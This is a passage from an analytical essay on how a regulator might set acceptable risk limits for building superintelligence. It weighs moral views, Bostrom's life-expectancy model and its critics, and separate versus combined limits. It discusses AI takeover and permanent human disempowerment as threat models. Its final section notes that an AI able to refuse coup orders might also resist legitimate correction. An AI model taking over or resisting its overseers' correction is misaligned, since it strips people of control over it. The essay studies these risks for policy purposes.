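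Averaging gives extreme views a lot of influence. Suppose a fourth view gives vast suffering a weight of 10,000, so that its weighted sum is about 101%. Even if the regulator thinks this view is only 1% likely to be right, it adds about one percentage point to the average, enough to use up the whole limit. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could exploit this by claiming to hold such a view. Supporters of the project could present several slightly different versions of the present-focused view and ask for a share of the probability for each.

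Using extinction as the unit creates a further distortion. Suppose disempowerment loses 80 points of value on each of two theories, while extinction loses 100 points on the first and 1 point on the second. Their weights for disempowerment are then 0.8 and 80, which average 40.4. Disempowerment is equally bad on both theories, yet the average is about fifty times the first theory's weight because extinction hardly matters on the second. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have long struggled to put different theories on a common scale, and they have no agreed solution.

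Using the median instead of the average would limit the effect of exaggerated weights. The median of the three sums is 0.94%, and it would remain 0.94% if the weight in the suffering-focused view rose from 100 to a million. But that increase would also have no effect on the median if the suffering-focused view were correct.

In 2009, Nick Bostrom described a moral parliament in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability of being right, and the delegates bargain and vote. With 100 seats divided 40, 40 and 20, a simple vote would approve the project by 80 to 20. Extreme weights bring no advantage here, because a delegate who gives suffering a weight of 10,000 still has one vote.

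Bargaining could produce a better result than a simple vote. Suppose engineers can cut the chance of vast suffering from 0.01% to 0.002% with a safeguard that raises the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. The suffering-focused score falls from 1.74% to 0.96%, which is within the limit, and the middle score falls to 0.80%. Nearly everyone gains, and the present-focused delegates lose almost nothing because their score rises by less than 0.01 percentage points.

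But a bloc with 80 of 100 votes has no need to bargain. In Bostrom's version, the delegates act as if a lottery would decide, with 20 votes giving a 20% chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to make concessions. The result still depends heavily on who allocates the seats and who decides which options the delegates may consider. Delegates could also bluff about what they would accept.

A regulator who doesn't want to assign probabilities to moral views can publish a range of results. For this project the range is 0.50% to 1.74%, which includes the limit, so it does not settle whether the project may go ahead, but it does show where the disagreement lies. The dispute over vast suffering accounts for 0.98 of the 1.24 percentage points between the two ends, disempowerment for 0.15, lock-in for 0.08 and power concentration for 0.03. Developers who wanted approval would therefore do more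 to satisfy their critics by reducing the chance of vast suffering than by cutting any other risk by the same proportion.

Ranges of weights are easy to manipulate. An opponent can widen the range until no project gives a clear result, and an official who wants a particular answer can pick a weight in the range that produces it. Publishing the range before the forecasts would prevent some of this, as would a fixed rule for cases where the results fall on both sides of the limit.

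The strictest such rule requires a pass under every reasonable set of weights. The example fails it because of the suffering-focused score of 1.74%. There is a good argument for this rule when the decision is irreversible, because a government can lift an overly cautious ban the next year but cannot undo a catastrophe by withdrawing a permit.

The difficulty is deciding which weights are "reasonable", because anyone who gets an extreme set accepted gains a veto. If vast suffering had a weight of 1,000, the project would pass only if the probability of such suffering were below 0.00026%, which nobody could demonstrate. An infinite weight would rule out every project. The regulator could admit only finite, positive weights and require each set to be supported by, say, a tenth of a citizens' assembly. This would exclude some sincere moral views, including the one Mogensen's argument supports.

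In this example, the three views differ mainly in the weight they give to vast suffering. If vast suffering had its own limit, as the previous section proposed, the other four outcomes would add up to 0.48% on the present-focused view and 0.74% on the other two. The project would then stay under a 1% combined limit whether the regulator averaged the views, let delegates vote, published a range or required a pass under all three. People who give great weight to suffering would still have reason to argue about how low its limit should be.

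## What happens to the threshold when the list grows?

The strictness of a 1% limit depends on which outcomes it counts. Suppose extinction could come only through an AI takeover and would follow a quarter of takeovers, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates. A 1% limit on extinction then allows a 4% risk of takeover. If the regulator applies the 1% limit to takeover instead, developers have to make a takeover four times less likely, and the risk of extinction can be at most 0.25%.

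Severity weights reduce this effect a little. If a takeover that everyone survives has a weight of 0.8, the average takeover has a weight of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.85. A 1% limit on the weighted sum then allows a 1.18% risk of takeover, including a 0.29% risk of extinction.

People who want superintelligence soon might ask the regulator to raise the limit whenever it adds an outcome, so that a 1% limit on extinction risk becomes a 4% limit on takeover risk. If every takeover had the same 25% chance of killing everyone, the two limits would allow the same projects. But the gentle design described earlier, which has a 10% risk of takeover and a 0.1% risk of extinction, would meet the extinction limit and exceed the takeover limit. Whether the limit should rise depends on how the regulator chose it.

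### Deriving a limit from the alternative

One way to get a number is to ask when building superintelligence would be better than keeping the ban. Let extinction have a value of 0, success a value of 1, and the baseline a value of b. On this scale, an outcome's severity weight is 1 minus its value. The expected value of the project is then 1 minus the weighted sum of its risks, and building is better than the ban only if

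w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … < 1 − b.

The right side depends on how good life under the ban would be, not on how many outcomes are on the list. If b is 0.9, the weighted sum has to stay below 10%. A regulator that counted only extinction would accept any extinction risk under 10%. If it also counted a 5% chance of disempowerment with a weight of 0.8, that outcome would take up 4 of the 10 percentage points, and extinction risk would have to stay below 6%.

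A regulator that derived its limit this way has no reason to raise the limit when the list grows. Leaving disempowerment off the list gives it a weight of zero, which amounts to counting it as a success. The shorter list seemed to leave more room for extinction risk only because it omitted another risk.

The figure 1 − b is a ceiling, because a project exactly at that limit is no better than the ban. A regulator could reasonably set its threshold well below the ceiling, since forecasts may be wrong and nobody can reverse the worst outcomes. The comparison also depends on the alternative chosen, since a project may be better than a permanent ban but worse than the same project ten years later.

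### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this kind of comparison from the point of view of people alive today. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He gets this by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

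(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below 1 − b, which is 97.1% because b is 40/1,400, or about 0.029.

The general formula for the limit includes quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding qualities of life, the limit is 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀). Making life twice as good raises the limit from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33.3%.

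Replying to a critic, Bostrom warned that the simple model shows only that a launch at a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. The paper adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His fuller models change the result considerably. One discounts future years by 3% a year, because people may care less about distant benefits. Others assume that life after success is twice as good, or that each extra year is worth less than the one before. The next table applies his figures to a choice between launching now and never launching, adding one assumption at a time.

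| Assumptions | b | Limit on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 0.03 | 97% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 0.56 | 44% |
| Life after success also twice as good | 0.28 | 72% |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 0.39 | 61% |

Allowing a delay lowers the acceptable risk much further. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive, but gives researchers time to make the system safer. Returning to plain years of life, Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

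(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should wait until the risk is about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If research halves the risk every year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to 3.4%, which takes about four years. The 97% figure therefore applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence at all.

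Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before full deployment. In his last model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Tests give partial information, so the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the average risk at launch ranges from about 4% to 21%, depending on the scenario. Testing slightly raises this average in some scenarios, because good results justify launching sooner.

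### Who does the model leave out?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers how long and how well they would live instead of what they want. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. People also care about their descendants and humanity's survival. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because young people who want their grandparents to live would prefer an early launch and old people who worry about their grandchildren would prefer a later one. Haggstrom replies that this still leaves out everyone who has not been born.

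A little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the delay model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest with a launch in about nine years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect to live another 774 years on average. If they accepted 697 years instead, they could wait nearly 22 years, by which time the risk would be about 16%.

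The same reader pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the plan would be very unequal. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but a model that counts only expected years of life can't include them.

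Bostrom does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one bloc in a moral parliament. That justifies working out what the view implies, but not using the result as a regulator's limit, because the other views in that parliament would imply their own limits.

Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. No value of b can represent this requirement, because a project could be better than the ban for nearly everyone even if they never agreed to it. Consent therefore has to be a separate condition, like the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

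### Adding outcomes that people survive

Bostrom's limit applies only to extinction. If a misaligned AI took power but let people live for 1,400 comfortable years, the result would count as a success in his model. He notes that, on his assumptions, even a 100% probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be tolerable, since such a system might not kill everyone. Someone who values self-government would not accept that limit.

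Suppose there is a 20% chance that people survive in a world worth only a tenth as much as success. This outcome has a weight of 0.9, so it adds 18 percentage points (20% × 0.9) to the weighted sum. The limit is still 97.1%, but the highest probability of extinction it allows falls to about 79%.

A tenth of success is equivalent to 140 good years, more than the 40 years people can expect under the ban. An outcome can therefore be better than the baseline and still count against the limit, because it replaces something far better.

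Outcomes worse than death use up the limit much faster. A LessWrong reader argued that Bostrom had overlooked futures in which a powerful few align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Others replied that rulers would have no economic use for human servants, but some answered that rulers may want to dominate people for its own sake. If such a future had a value of −10, its weight would be 11. A 5% chance of it would leave room for a 42% risk of extinction, and a chance of just under 9% would use up the whole limit.

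### The limit on a long-term view

The limit is usually much stricter for people who give equal weight to future generations. If humanity could have a good future lasting millions of years, a short delay loses very little of it. Someone might put b at 0.999, which makes the whole limit 0.1%. The 20% chance of poor survival took up less than a fifth of Bostrom's limit, but it would take up 180 times this one. Even if nothing else could go wrong, this limit would allow at most a 0.11% chance of that outcome.

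A high b requires both caring about the future and believing that humanity would probably get a comparably good one later if it kept the ban for now. The next table shows how different expectations about the ban affect the limit. The figures are invented, and in every row superintelligence succeeds once the ban ends, if humanity can still build it.

| Expectation about the ban | b | Limit |
|---|---|---|
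| It lasts one year, with a 0.1% chance that some other disaster destroys humanity's future | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| It lasts 100 years, with the same danger each year | 0.905 | 9.5% |
| No other disaster occurs, but there is a 30% chance that the ban becomes permanent and leaves a future worth a tenth of success | 0.73 | 27% |

Two people who care equally about future generations could thus disagree about the limit by a factor of 270. Bostrom warns that a pause could become a permanent ban, which is a strong reason for any ban to include clear conditions for ending it. If governments could realistically meet those conditions, b would be higher, which would justify a stricter limit while the ban lasts.

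*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the steady risk of other disasters while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also thought selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks, as Bostrom's results later illustrated.

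The difference comes from the yearly danger of waiting in the formula for the best time to launch, which is a 2.5% chance of dying for an individual but, for humanity, the chance that some other disaster ruins the future. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a successful launch would end that danger, and research still removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, then waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 0.9%, compared with 19% for the individual. If other disasters are five times as likely, the figure for humanity is about 4.5%.

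### The same dangers under a ban

A ban could also lead to some of the outcomes on the list. Governments might later use the powerful apparatus they created to enforce it against their own citizens. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups. An international ban without such exemptions might avoid this, but he thinks strict worldwide enforcement would carry some risk of global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, the least cooperative states might keep developing the technology.

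He gives no probabilities for these dangers, and one reader dismissed most of his list as straw men. A ban might also make tyranny less likely by keeping the most powerful systems away from would-be dictators. A regulator therefore needs to estimate how likely each outcome is under both the ban and a permit. The next table uses invented figures and puts each future in only one row.

| Outcome | Weight | Probability with a permit | Probability under the ban |
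|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 0.8 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Extreme power concentration | 0.6 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| **Weighted sum** | | **3.1%** | **1.9%** |

Suppose 2% of the value of success would also be lost under the ban because people would go without cures and other benefits. The baseline is then worth 1 − 0.02 − 0.019, or 0.961, and the limit is 3.9%. The project passes with 3.1%. But if the regulator counted power concentration against the project but not against the ban, the limit would be 2.7% and the project would fail.

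Adding an outcome leaves the total limit unchanged only if b already includes everything that could happen under the ban. If it doesn't, the new outcome has to go on both sides. With qᵢ for the probability of outcome i under the ban and s for the other losses the ban would cause, the rule becomes

w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + … < s.

Only the risk that the project adds counts against it. An outcome that is equally likely with or without the project cancels out, however terrible it is, and one that the project makes less likely counts in its favour.

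The worse a government runs its ban, the lower b becomes and the more risk a developer may impose. Officials who enforced the ban by spying on everyone would strengthen the case for a more dangerous project. It would be better to enforce the ban differently, so a regulator should base b on the best ban that governments could realistically maintain. Bostrom's concerns are then mainly reasons to design the ban carefully, for example by inspecting large data centres without monitoring private citizens.

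### One limit or several?

The break-even rule leads naturally to a combined limit because it considers only the total loss. Aviation regulators use separate limits instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309, sorts failures by how much harm they would do and allows the worse ones less often.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
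|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No fixed numerical limit |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

A manufacturer can't make up for excessive catastrophic risk by eliminating minor failures. The rules also prohibit any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A regulator of superintelligence could similarly require that no single training fault or person's order be enough to cause a permanent disaster.

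The aviation limits apply to each kind of failure separately, so the length of the list matters. The corresponding European guidance explains how regulators reached a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. They wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur no more than once in ten million flight-hours. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures like this, and divided the total equally among them. If they had assumed two hundred, each limit would have been half as large.

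If a regulator wants to cap the total risk from superintelligence at 1% and sets separate limits for five equally weighted outcomes, it can allow 0.2% for each. If it adds a sixth, it must cut each limit to about 0.17% or accept a total of 1.2%. A combined limit can stay at 1%, because any risk from the new outcome leaves less of the limit for the others.

Separate limits and a combined limit can each give bad results when used alone. Suppose there are five outcomes, each with a weight of 1 and its own limit of 0.5%. A project with a 0.49% chance of every outcome would pass, even though its total risk is 2.45%. A project with a 0.6% chance of extinction and no other risk would fail, even though its total risk is about a quarter as large. A combined limit of 1% would reverse both decisions. But a project with a 0.99% chance of extinction and no other risk would also pass, which people who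 care most about survival might find unacceptable.

Separate limits also require value judgements. If a regulator allows three times as much risk of lock-in as of extinction, it has decided that lock-in is less serious or harder to prevent. But it doesn't have to decide exactly how bad lock-in is compared with extinction. A regulator can also use both methods, as the EU's AI Act does. The combined limit would cap the total from many small risks, and the separate limits would keep any one outcome from using up that total.

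### When safer machines help a dictator

The choice of which outcomes to count matters most when reducing one risk increases another. Developers could make an AI takeover less likely by building systems that follow every order, but such systems would also help someone planning a coup. Systems that refuse to help with a coup need some ability to disobey. If their judgement is poor, they might also resist a legitimate attempt to correct them.

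The next table compares three invented designs. The first leaves the AI a lot of discretion. The second obeys whoever is in charge. The third is almost as obedient, but important orders need approval from several independent bodies, outside auditors can read the instructions, and the AI refuses orders to seize power. Takeover has a weight of 0.85, as before, and human seizure of power has a weight of 0.6.

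| | Wide discretion | Strict obedience | Shared command |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0.80% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| Permanent seizure of power by a few people | 0.20% | 0.70% | 0.20% |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.80%** | **0.59%** | **0.33%** |

If a budget counted only AI takeover, strict obedience would rank first. Developers would even have a reason not to add shared command, because the ability to refuse orders slightly raises the risk of takeover. The risk of a coup would be more than three times as high, but the budget would not count it.

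With a combined limit of 0.6%, the strictly obedient design narrowly passes. The fall in takeover risk makes up for the higher risk of a coup, but only if 0.6 is the right weight for a seizure of power. With a weight of 0.7, the weighted sum would be 0.66% and the design would fail. Since people disagree about whether human or AI rule would be worse, a decision that depends on such a small difference would be hard to defend.

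Separate limits of 0.5% would rule out the first two designs, one for its takeover risk and the other for its coup risk. Only the shared-command design would pass. Developers would have to look for ways to reduce both risks instead of trading one for the other.

If no design like the third were possible, though, separate limits would keep the ban in place even when strict obedience was clearly better than the baseline. With b at 0.99, for example, the break-even limit would be 1%, well above the strictly obedient design's 0.59%. The regulator would be giving up some expected value to avoid a 0.7% chance of a few people permanently ruling everyone else. Many citizens might accept that trade-off, particularly if further research could produce a better design within a few years. The case for keeping the ban would weaken if the research made no progress and people were dying of diseases that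 superintelligence could cure.
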